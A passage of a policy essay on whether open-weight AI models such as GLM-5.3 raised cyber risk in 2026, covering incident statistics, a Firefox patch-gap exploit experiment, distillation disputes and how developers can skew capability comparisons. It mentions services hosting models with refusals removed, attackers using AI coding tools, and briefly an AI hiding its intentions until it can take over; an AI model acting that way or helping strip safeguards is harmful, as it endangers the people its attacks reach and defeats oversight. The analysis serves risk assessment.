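How much an organization gains from a head start depends on how fast it can act. According to The Next Web, Clem Delangue, who runs the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, of the nonprofit SaferAI, calls that overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. This is a good reason not to give the gang a better model early. It also means five months may be too short for the hospital, unless its software suppliers do most of the repairs.

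Developers also have some control over the lag, because it depends on what a handful of companies decide to publish. Maier reports that Moonshot measured how well its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, could write working exploits and deliberately reduced that ability before the planned release of the weights in November. If other companies do the same, and users can't easily restore the ability with further training, open-weight models could fall further behind in writing exploits while they catch up in everything else.

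## What was observed after capable models became free to download

Z.ai's release of GLM-5.3 at the end of August 2026 was something like a natural experiment. In April, several people had predicted what would happen if criminals got a model like Claude Mythos Preview. Less than five months later, criminals could download a model nearly as good at building exploits.

Attackers and defenders everywhere got GLM-5.3 on the same day, so there is no control group of places without the model. Researchers can only compare the periods before and after the release, and much else was changing that year.

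### What people predicted

The AI researcher Nathan Lambert collects some of the April warnings in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026), published in his newsletter, Interconnects. The podcast host Rob Wiblin said it would be "an actual disaster" if Mythos Preview fell into the hands of criminals or hostile states. Zvi Mowshowitz predicted chaos, with attackers holding previously unknown flaws in nearly all the world's software. Anthropic wrote that the fallout "could be severe" if such capabilities spread. In June, leaders of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance warned that AI was only months from dramatically accelerating cyber threats, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026).

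It is hard to say whether these warnings came true, because Anthropic's "could be severe" is compatible with almost any outcome, and neither Wiblin nor Mowshowitz specified how much damage would count as a disaster or as chaos.

Lambert had been sceptical of earlier warnings about open-weight models but took the warning about digital infrastructure more seriously. Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* called this danger far more tangible than the hypothetical biological risks people had raised about GPT-4. But more than a month after Z.ai published the weights, Lambert saw little public evidence that much had changed. He concluded that if Anthropic had accidentally published Mythos in April, the world would have been "more or less fine". He thought the existing rise in hacking would have accelerated, without creating a new kind of danger.

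At about the same time, Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic concluded that GLM-5.3 significantly increased the capabilities available to malicious actors. Both could be right, because Lambert was describing only what attackers had visibly done.

Lambert's conclusion about April is harder to defend. Anthropic's partners had almost five months' head start before GLM-5.3 came out. If Anthropic had published the model in April, attackers and defenders would have started at the same time. The record after August can't show whether a quiet September means that the model was never very dangerous or that the delay worked.

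### October

The quiet ended in September, when a serious flaw in GitLab, a platform where companies store and manage their source code, let outsiders read files on its servers. Attackers began using the flaw one day after its disclosure (Arghire, 2026, *GitLab Vulnerability Exploited One Day After Disclosure*). The American cybersecurity agency CISA gave government agencies three days to install the fix (Fadilpašić, 2026, *CISA warns hackers are exploiting this max severity GitLab flaw*). In October, GitLab had to fix two more flaws with the maximum severity score of 10 (eSecurity Planet, 2026, *GitLab Patches Second 10.0 RCE Flaw in October, Forcing Another Security Update*). Hackers used a flaw of that severity to attack Alpine Linux, an open-source operating system project.

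The most alarming flaws were in PHP, a programming language behind a large share of the world's websites. They had gone unnoticed for years until researchers found them using AI. The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell* (2026) describes two flaws rated 9.2 out of 10 and the emergency fixes that developers scheduled after news of the flaws leaked. Several European governments took websites offline on October 21. Attackers were soon using the flaws against Palo Alto Networks firewalls whose owners had left the control panels exposed to the internet. By then people were calling the month "Black October".

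These disclosures are poor evidence of harm. When a researcher finds an old flaw and developers fix it, the number of disclosed serious vulnerabilities rises even though the software gets safer. Epoch AI's figures also show disclosures rising sharply in April and May, well before anyone could download GLM-5.3.

Counts of actual break-ins are better evidence. Claims Journal's *Overwhelmed Cyber Firms Turn Away Hack Victims as AI-Powered Attacks Surge* (2026) reports the results of a Reuters survey of 16 companies that investigate, insure against or otherwise deal with hacking.

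| Company | What it counted | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GuidePoint Security | Regular customers' calls for response teams | Five times as many |
| Sygnia | Cyberattacks | Three times October 2025 |
| Cisco | Incidents | More than twice its 2026 average |
| Kroll | Incidents | Up 72% on October 2025 |
| LevelBlue | Incidents | Up 60% on October 2025 |
| Rapid7 | Incidents | Up 41% on October 2025, severe ones level |
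| Booz Allen Hamilton | Incidents | Up 27% on October 2025 |
| Sophos and Huntress | Incidents | Same as October 2025 |

Calls for help probably overstate the increase in break-ins. Some came from customers who had read about PHP and wanted to know whether they were exposed. *The humans burning out on AI's cyber frontlines* (Sabin, 2026) describes responders dealing with false alarms and hundreds of supposed exploits, many of which didn't work. On October 29, Sygnia was so busy that it turned away as many victims as it had in the first half of the year. Those victims presumably called other companies, so several companies could have counted requests about the same break-in.

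Seven companies in the table compared attacks or incidents with October 2025. The median increase was 41%, though two of the seven saw no increase. Judging by Rapid7's figures, the additional attacks were mostly minor. In the risk model described earlier, October looks more like an increase in the number of attempts than in the damage from each success.

The biggest exception was the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, from which hackers stole $6 billion on October 29. Lambert warns against reading much into this, because cryptocurrency companies have been losing money to hackers for years. The theft would be evidence about open-weight models only if investigators found that the thieves had used one.

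### Whether GLM-5.3 was responsible

*AISN #84* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) attributes the unusual number of flaws and incidents to AI, which finds flaws and helps hackers use them. That is probably right about AI in general, but it is much less clear how much GLM-5.3 contributed.

The timing fits the disclosures of new software flaws better than the release of GLM-5.3. If the model had been the main cause, incidents should have started rising in September, but responders describe a sudden overload in October, when attackers had several new flaws in very common software to use. The delay doesn't rule out the model, because attackers may have needed a few weeks to build it into their tools. Monthly incident counts from the same companies, from July onwards, would help to separate these explanations.

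Other things changed over the same period. A GuidePoint analyst told Sabin that ransomware gangs had already returned from their usual summer lull before October. Comparing October with the previous October removes that seasonal effect but includes everything else that happened during the year. Rapid7 described the 41% rise it reported as part of a year-long climb, most of which came before GLM-5.3. Closed models had also improved and, according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, were still well ahead. An attacker who got past a closed model's safeguards in October would have had a stronger tool than GLM-5.3.

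Investigators can rarely tell which model an attacker used. They find the malicious program or the stolen password, but a program looks much the same whichever model wrote it. The Hacker News' *CyberStrikeAI Uses 44 AI Agents to Automate Hacking Operations Against Japan Targets* (2026) describes one of three recent campaigns in which the security company TrendAI found that attackers had used AI. Even when investigators can name the tool, as in this case, they may not learn which model it used, because such tools often work with different models.

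### Lambert's revised claim

On October 30 Lambert said he largely stood by his earlier view but was "nervous about it", and thought he should have explained what he meant by "fine". He now expected the software industry to be forced into an expensive change in how it works. He also gave more credit to people in AI safety who had predicted a period of instability without exaggerating it. He still thought "fine" suited readers who had expected some turbulence, but considered it an understatement for those who hadn't.

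This correction is fair, but the revised claim is about as hard to test as the warnings. Lambert distinguishes between technology companies having to work extra hard and public infrastructure failing. In October, technology companies clearly had to work extra hard, but public infrastructure did not fail, apart from the websites that governments took down themselves. Most of the argument is about outcomes in between. It would be easier to settle if both sides predicted a figure before a release, such as how much insured losses from hacking would rise in the following year.

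Mowshowitz's view in October was closer to Lambert's than the April warnings suggest. On October 29, the day of the Binance theft, Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *AI #192* that most of the important hacks so far had been by "red teamers and white hats", people who break into systems to get them fixed. There had therefore been no major damage, but he did not expect that to last.

### The patch gap

Epoch AI's Firefox experiment shows one way a free model gives attackers new options. GLM-5.3 attacked during the patch gap, the time between a fix's publication and its arrival on users' computers. According to Ament and colleagues, few attackers could exploit this gap in the past because they needed either a lot of time and expertise or access to one of the best closed models. GLM-5.3 could do the work in under two days.

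*Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* found a median of 19 days between the publication of a fix and its release in the Firefox updates studied. An attacker who needs two days to build an exploit from the fix would have 17 days to use it before the update. A model that worked twice as fast would add only one day to those 17, but cutting the gap to a week would remove 12. Firefox and Chrome now update weekly, and Ament and colleagues recommend keeping fixes private until they are ready to release. Firefox is close to the best case for defenders because it updates itself, while companies typically take many weeks or months to patch business software.

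The experiment also shows why a capability can be free to download and still not be in common use. The $1,000 cost of each attack excludes preparation. The researchers spent more than $100,000 on Firefox in total, and a similar amount on Google Chrome without ever succeeding. A criminal group would have to pay some of those costs or get the tools from someone who had already paid them. Ament and colleagues make no claim about whether open-weight models help attackers more than defenders overall.

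Lambert points out that an attacker with a working exploit still has to get people to visit a malicious page. But criminals have been doing that for decades. If the exploit was the step they couldn't manage, a model that supplies it could make a large difference.

The GitLab attack in September shows that real attackers can act within a day of a disclosure, but some were that fast before modern AI. Attackers were using the Log4Shell flaw within hours of its disclosure in December 2021, a year before ChatGPT came out. AI's contribution therefore lies in how many flaws attackers can use this quickly and how many people can do it. A single fast attack is not evidence of either.

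### Which models attackers choose

If attackers keep using closed models when they could download a capable one, then *a*, the share of people who would otherwise use the download, may be well below 1. In *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, Saxe (2026) instead expects attackers to favor downloadable models. Closed models leave a record of every request, which may expose the methods and targets of an attacker who is caught later. Saxe argues that this limited criminals' use of AI until GLM-5.2 gave them a good model without the surveillance. He adds that attackers are unlikely to rely heavily on models whose developers have teams dedicated to blocking them.

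Not all attackers have behaved this way, though it is a plausible account of a careful criminal's incentives. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to attack about thirty organizations. The group could have downloaded a Chinese open-weight model and left no record with an American company. In the same month, Google described malware from a Russian state group that did use an open-weight model, sending its requests to Qwen through a hosting service.

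Both cases predate GLM-5.2, and in 2025 Claude was much better at this sort of work than any open-weight model. The Chinese group may have accepted the monitoring because it had no comparable alternative. If so, its choice doesn't show that skilled attackers would ignore an equally good downloadable model.

Reports of misuse also make closed models look more popular with attackers than they are. Anthropic can search its own records for suspicious accounts, but nobody has such records for a model running on a criminal's own computer. Suppose 40 attackers use closed models and 60 use open-weight ones. If developers catch half of the first group and investigators trace 5% of the second, the public learns of 20 cases involving closed models and 3 involving open-weight ones. Closed models account for 87% of the known cases, though only 40% of the attackers used them.

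Even a complete record of attackers' choices wouldn't be enough to determine *a*, because an attacker may use Claude for convenience and switch to GLM-5.3 an hour after Anthropic closes the account. The most useful evidence would be what people did after losing access, but the developer can no longer observe them at that point.

Switching has also become easier. *Kimi K3.1 Pro, the new cyber reality, and Muse musings* (Lambert, 2026) links to two services that host open-weight models with their refusals removed, so customers don't need to download or modify anything. Ordinary hosting companies may not be much of an obstacle either. Ament and colleagues presented their work as a security exercise but otherwise behaved like real attackers, and no provider's safeguards stopped them. An assessor shouldn't assume that a hosting company monitors its customers, although it can in principle.

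### What "nothing has happened yet" can show

Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* distinguishes dangers that people can wait to see before responding from dangers that give no warning. It puts criminal hacking in the first group because people already get hacked every day, and if open-weight models make this worse, the damage will be visible and may run to billions of dollars, but society will survive to respond. The second group includes an AI system that hides its intentions until it is ready to take over.

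Waiting to see whether harm increases works for common cybercrime partly because incidents are so frequent. If a company normally handles 100 incidents a month, chance alone will seldom take the number above 120, so a 30% rise would be noticeable within a month. The company may not know what caused a rise, but a flat count is evidence that its customers haven't suffered a large increase. The results from Sophos and Huntress therefore deserve some weight.

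Saxe similarly points to a longer record. AI that can write convincing scam messages has been widely available for a few years, yet attackers "haven't completely revolutionized their operations" with it. Millions of people receive scam messages, so someone would probably have noticed a complete transformation. But this doesn't show that attackers will be equally slow to use a model that builds exploits. Saxe also notes that skilled, well-funded teams could already break into any organization they wanted. AI may help these teams little but greatly help people who previously couldn't break into anything.

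Few reported attacks that autumn is better evidence about extortion than about espionage, because ransomware gangs announce themselves to get money, while spies try to stay hidden and victims may not discover them for months or years. Defenders using the same models can also hide how much the models help attackers. If attackers make twice as many attempts and defenders stop twice as large a share of them, the number of break-ins may hardly change.

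A few months without a biological attack provide almost no evidence about whether a new capability has raised the risk. In the earlier example, the capability raised the chance of a catastrophic attack from 0.10% to 0.40% a year. Three months without an attack would be almost equally likely at either rate (99.975% at the lower and 99.9% at the higher). As a rule of thumb, if no attack happens for *n* years, the highest yearly rate still reasonably compatible with the record is about 3/*n*, so it would take about 750 years without an attack to rule out a rate of 0.40%.

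An attacker would also need time. The novices in the laboratory trial had eight weeks of supervised access to equipment, and most still failed. Someone who started with a newly released model in September could be months from success, and other people might not know about the attempt. A model could therefore have raised the risk considerably without any public evidence of it.

Investigators could look for earlier signs, such as suspicious orders to companies that make DNA, arrests, or accounts that developers closed because the user asked about pathogens. These are more common than attacks, so investigators would notice a change in their number sooner. But account closures happen only with models that someone is monitoring.

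## How availability evidence is distorted, and the checks on it

Reported attacks reveal little about rare disasters, so a claim that a capability is already available usually depends on comparing models. The developer who wants to release a model often makes that comparison. Several of the errors below are well documented, mostly as honest mistakes. Deliberate distortion is much harder to prove, because the published results look the same whether the developer chose a convenient test for good or bad reasons.

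### Choosing the comparison

A poorly chosen comparison can make a capability look available months before it is. In one documented case, such a comparison led to mistaken claims that GPT-5.5 was as good at hacking as Claude Mythos Preview.

Anyone with enough test results can also deliberately make a new model look no more capable than its rivals. Suppose the new model is better than a rival, but each of ten independent tests has a 15% probability of showing no difference by chance. The probability that at least one does so is 1 − 0.85^10, or about 80%. A developer could report only that test, and every number it published would be accurate. There is no proof that a developer has done this to justify a release. Z.ai published both the ExploitBench scores, which set GLM-5.3 far apart from its rivals, and the CyberGym scores, which made them all look alike.

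### How much effort each model gets

Suppose testers give two models the same security tasks. On a single attempt, the new model has a 20% chance of solving a task and the rival has a 5% chance. If one success is enough, a model with success rate *p* per attempt has a 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k* chance of solving the task in *k* attempts.

| Attempts for the new model | Attempts for the rival | New model's score | Rival's score |
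|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 20% | 5% |
| 1 | 5 | 20% | 23% |
| 10 | 10 | 89% | 40% |
| 100 | 100 | 100% | 99% |

The models are the same in every row. A developer who wanted to show that its model added nothing could use the second row, in which the rival gets five times as many attempts. The models also look equal in the last row, where the effort is equal. Equal effort is therefore not enough for a fair test, and testers also have to choose an amount of effort that matches the attacker they are worried about.

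An attacker on a defended network may get only one or two attempts before someone notices, so the first row is the best guide for that case. Someone building an exploit on their own computer can fail a hundred times without anyone knowing. For that person, the rival is a substitute for the new model, but it needs about 44 attempts to match what the new model does in ten.

Unequal effort is common in published comparisons. OpenAI, for example, gave gpt-oss extra training that its open-weight rivals didn't get. Nobody has caught a developer deliberately holding back its own model in a risk assessment, but companies have an incentive to do so, because they want a high score when they advertise a model and a low one when they assess its danger. Outsiders could look for this by comparing the number of attempts and the tools the model was given in the advertised tests and in the risk assessment.

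### Models trained on a rival's answers

Export officials ask how far a foreign product depends on American technology. In 2026, a similar question about AI models became the subject of a diplomatic dispute over distillation. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* describes distillation as using a stronger model's outputs to train a weaker one.

In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges with Claude (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, 2026). Just Security reports that OpenAI made a similar complaint about DeepSeek to a congressional committee that month. By September, Anthropic was accusing seven Chinese companies, and *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) gives the following counts for five of them.

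| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 |

On September 8, three American security agencies issued an advisory naming six Chinese companies. According to CyberScoop, the agencies called distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of these companies' strategy. On September 30, OpenAI publicly accused Moonshot of distilling models (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*).

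China's commerce ministry called the American claims groundless and argued that distillation is a neutral technique that American companies use too (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). Chen and Li, who write for the state-run newspaper Global Times, add that the agencies published no evidence. Researchers outside the Chinese government had made the same objection in July to claims about Kimi K3, according to Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*.

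Anthropic can see its own account records, so it is well placed to know whether a company collected Claude's answers, although outsiders can't check. It can't see how much those answers improved the company's models, and the number of exchanges is a poor guide. Zhipu, for example, used most of its exchanges to clean up material it had already collected.

Estimates of how much distillation helps Chinese AI companies differ widely. Anthropic wrote in February that Chinese progress depends "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) describes distillation as a very efficient way to get a model started on reasoning, but far from the main cause of Chinese progress, and expresses doubt that stopping it would hamper the companies massively. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, argued in April that distilled models'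 abilities may not last as American companies get better at blocking the practice (Axios, *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, 2026). If he is right, the lag between closed and open-weight models should grow once the blocking works, so researchers could partly test his view by measuring that lag.

A model's origin matters when developers want its availability to count in their favor, or when they predict that a capability will soon be available anyway. It doesn't matter for estimating what an attacker can do today, because a person who downloads Kimi K3 gets the same help whether or not Claude's answers went into its training.

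A forecast used to decide whether to release a model can itself depend on that decision. Suppose a company releases a closed model in January, arguing that the capability will be free to download by June. A rival then trains on the model's answers and publishes a similar open-weight model in June. The forecast was right, but partly because of the company's own release. If the company had kept its model private, the rival might have needed until autumn.

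If Anthropic's account is right, restricting a model also slows down copying. Anthropic had seen no attempts to distill Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which the public can't use. It reports that before releasing GLM-5.3, Zhipu tried to copy the hacking abilities of the public model, Fable. Zhipu gave up when Fable's safeguards got in the way, and turned to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's best model. But within five months GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview at building exploits, so the restriction didn't keep the capability scarce for long.

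Anthropic also alleges that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some customers' requests to Claude and returned Claude's answers as their own. It says Moonshot passed on almost 300,000 requests in one ten-day period. A researcher who tested Moonshot's open-weight model, Kimi, through the company's website might therefore have been measuring Claude, and would have wrongly concluded that Kimi had caught up. Testers can avoid this by running the downloaded weights themselves.

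It is also getting harder to tell which model learned from which, a problem Lambert calls "teacher ambiguity" in *How distillation is used today*. Open-weight models are now good enough to serve as teachers, so a developer no longer needs access to Claude or GPT. American developers use them too. According to Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox*, Thinking Machines used data from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to train Inkling. If Kimi learned from Claude, Inkling did too, indirectly. Thinking Machines could still fairly cite Kimi as an independent alternative to Inkling, because Kimi would exist without it. Moonshot would have a weaker case for citing Inkling, because Inkling's training used Kimi's data.

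### Developers who cite each other

Two developers could each justify weaker safeguards by pointing to the other. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than any rival it cites may not prevent this, because both developers could believe they are the stricter one, even though at most one can be.

Suppose companies A and B each block 90% of dangerous requests, and both have made OpenAI's promise. A tests B's model carelessly, concludes that B blocks only 70%, and lowers its own safeguards to 75%. B then makes the same kind of mistake, concludes that A blocks only 55%, and lowers its own safeguards to 60%. Each thinks it has kept its promise. A was wrong about B's safeguards at first, but they are weak now because A acted on its mistake.

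Williams and colleagues warn that bias and competitive pressure could lead companies to overrate their own safeguards and underrate their competitors'. They add that companies seem to lack rigorous methods for judging even their own safeguards. There is no public case of two developers weakening their safeguards because of such misjudgments.

### Scattered pieces and the assembled whole

Developers often argue that a model only repeats what is already on the internet. A US court considered a similar argument in 1979, in United States v. Progressive. The Progressive, a political magazine, planned to publish an article by Howard Morland about how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had no security clearance and had worked from public sources and interviews. The government argued that public information could still be too dangerous to publish once someone had compiled it.

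Judge Robert Warren temporarily blocked the article. He accepted that it was not a do-it-yourself guide, but thought it could help a medium-sized country avoid dead ends and build a bomb faster. He was in effect estimating the article's uplift over facts that were already public but scattered.

A researcher working for the defence then found a detailed weapons report on the open shelves of the Los Alamos laboratory's library, where officials had put it after declassifying it by mistake. Warren kept the ban. In September a Wisconsin newspaper published a letter by Charles Hansen, an amateur, that contained much of the same information as Morland's article. The government dropped the case, and no higher court ruled on the argument.

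The library report was available to anyone, but almost nobody knew it was there, so *a*, the share of interested people who would have found it, was probably close to zero. Hansen's letter, however, put an assembled account in a newspaper. The government's case was reasonable while the facts were scattered, but it became pointless once someone else had published them together.

Under Executive Order 13526, from 2009, American officials can classify a compilation of unclassified items if together they reveal a sensitive connection that the separate items don't. Evaluators could apply this test to an AI model by checking whether its answer contains a connection, an order of steps or a correction that isn't in any single available source.

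Having to assemble many facts can make a task hard even when each fact is easy to find. Suppose a task requires twenty public facts, and a novice has an independent 95% chance of finding and recognizing each one. The chance of getting all twenty is 0.95^20, or about 36%. An assessor who checked the facts one at a time would rate each as almost fully available, although most novices would fail the task.

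Trials give mixed evidence on how large this effect is in practice. AI made no clear difference when Zhang and colleagues gave every participant the key paper, but in the trial by Hong and colleagues, most of the internet-only group learned from scattered sources how to grow cells. An evaluator therefore has to test whether people can combine the scattered information.

### Denying availability that exists

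Officials and established companies can also make the opposite error and understate availability. The Commerce Department rejected an availability claim from makers of chip equipment, although GAO thought their evidence proved it. In the Progressive case, the government continued to defend the secrecy of information that was on a library shelf. Such mistakes are harmful because legitimate users lose access while attackers keep it.

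The distillation dispute gives officials a new way to make this error. A regulator might dismiss a Chinese model as stolen and leave it out of the comparison, even though it would still be on thousands of computers. The omission would exaggerate what an American restriction could achieve.

Established companies could gain from that. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) quotes Tian Feng, who used to run a research institute at the Chinese company SenseTime, calling Anthropic's allegations a "kick away the ladder" tactic. Tian is not neutral, since Anthropic later named SenseTime among the seven companies, but Anthropic does compete with the companies it accuses. Nearly 200 American startups have also urged their government not to cut off Chinese open-weight models, according to Chen and Li. Anthropic's commercial interest is a reason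 to check its evidence, but it doesn't show that the allegations are false or that Anthropic made them to shut out competitors.

### Independent testing

The most direct check is to have someone with no stake in the result run the comparison. Export officials accept such evidence, and Europe's Code of Practice generally calls for it. The British and American government institutes already compare AI models.

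Anyone can test an open-weight model, but testing a closed one before release requires the developer's consent. In September 2026, Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to the UK AI Security Institute (Ruberry, 2026, *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*). Later that month, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to let American officials review new models before the institute tested them (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). By October 12, a British minister had said the institute would keep its early access (Stan, 2026, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*). An outside check that a company or a foreign government can suspend is much weaker than the Defense Department's right to see the evidence in an export case.

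Testing takes the testers' time and may delay the release. Efforts to stop distillation may also make the results less reliable. MeriTalk reports that the American security agencies advised companies to subtly alter a model's answers if the companies suspect distillation. Anthropic describes the warning signs as huge numbers of repetitive requests about a few subjects, and a benchmark can look much the same. An evaluator using an ordinary account might therefore get worse answers without knowing it, and conclude that a closed model was no better than its open-weight rivals. To be sure of avoiding this, testers need the developer's cooperation, which makes them less independent.

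### Publishing the comparison models

A developer can't easily pick a weak or outdated comparison if it has to publish its list of comparison models before testing. Under export controls, anyone claiming that a product is already available abroad has to name the foreign product they rely on. Alaga and Chen want AI developers to state their baselines. Meta promises to publish results for a class of comparable models, but it chooses the class itself.

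A list of models takes almost no effort to write, but keeping it current means repeating the tests. SecureBio's comparison for gpt-oss was already missing two Chinese models when OpenAI published it. Attackers can also use a list to find the most dangerous model. Developers could reduce that risk by naming all the models publicly and giving the detailed scores only to a regulator.

### Excluding derived models

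Export claimants should disclose any reliance on American technology, but no AI company's clause requires a similar disclosure. For one purpose, California's law goes much further and ignores information from any foundation model, whoever trained it.

No one can inspect a model and list whose answers it was trained on. A rule excluding copied models from the evidence would therefore depend heavily on the records of the company alleging the copying. That company would have a reason not to look for copying if it wanted to count a rival's model as evidence of availability, and a reason to exaggerate the copying if it wanted the model ignored.

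Reporting two figures would be better. Suppose the open-weight model in the opening example had learned from the developer's previous model. The developer should still report that the new release adds only one point for a novice who already has the open-weight model. It should also report the full five-point gain over internet access alone, because its own earlier release may have contributed to the other four points.

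### Running totals and expiry dates

A running total would reveal risk creep. Tse and colleagues propose something similar in their periodic reviews, and OpenAI's fixed 2021 baseline for biology partly serves this purpose for one company. Nobody keeps a total for the whole industry. Keeping one would require companies to run the same tests and share the results with a regulator or industry body. It would also require occasional new trials with people who have no AI, who are getting harder to find.

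An expiry date would force a developer to show again that the alternative still exists and is still comparable. None of the company clauses has one. The EU Code comes closest, because a developer loses its exemption if the reference model stops counting as safe. Export law strictly limits how long a president's override lasts, but a finding of availability stands until the Bureau of Industry and Security chooses to reopen it.

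How soon a finding about availability should be rechecked depends on the alternative. If a developer relies on a weakness in a rival's closed model, a few weeks would be sensible, since Anthropic fixed the weakness in Fable in under three weeks. An open-weight model stays available, so the recheck date matters mainly for anyone who refuses to count that model as an alternative. Given a lag of four to seven months, a regulator who finds that nothing comparable is available should expect to recheck within half a year. Rerunning a benchmark that often is practical, but repeating an eight-week laboratory trial with 153 people is not, so most rechecks would have to rely on benchmarks, which are weaker evidence.
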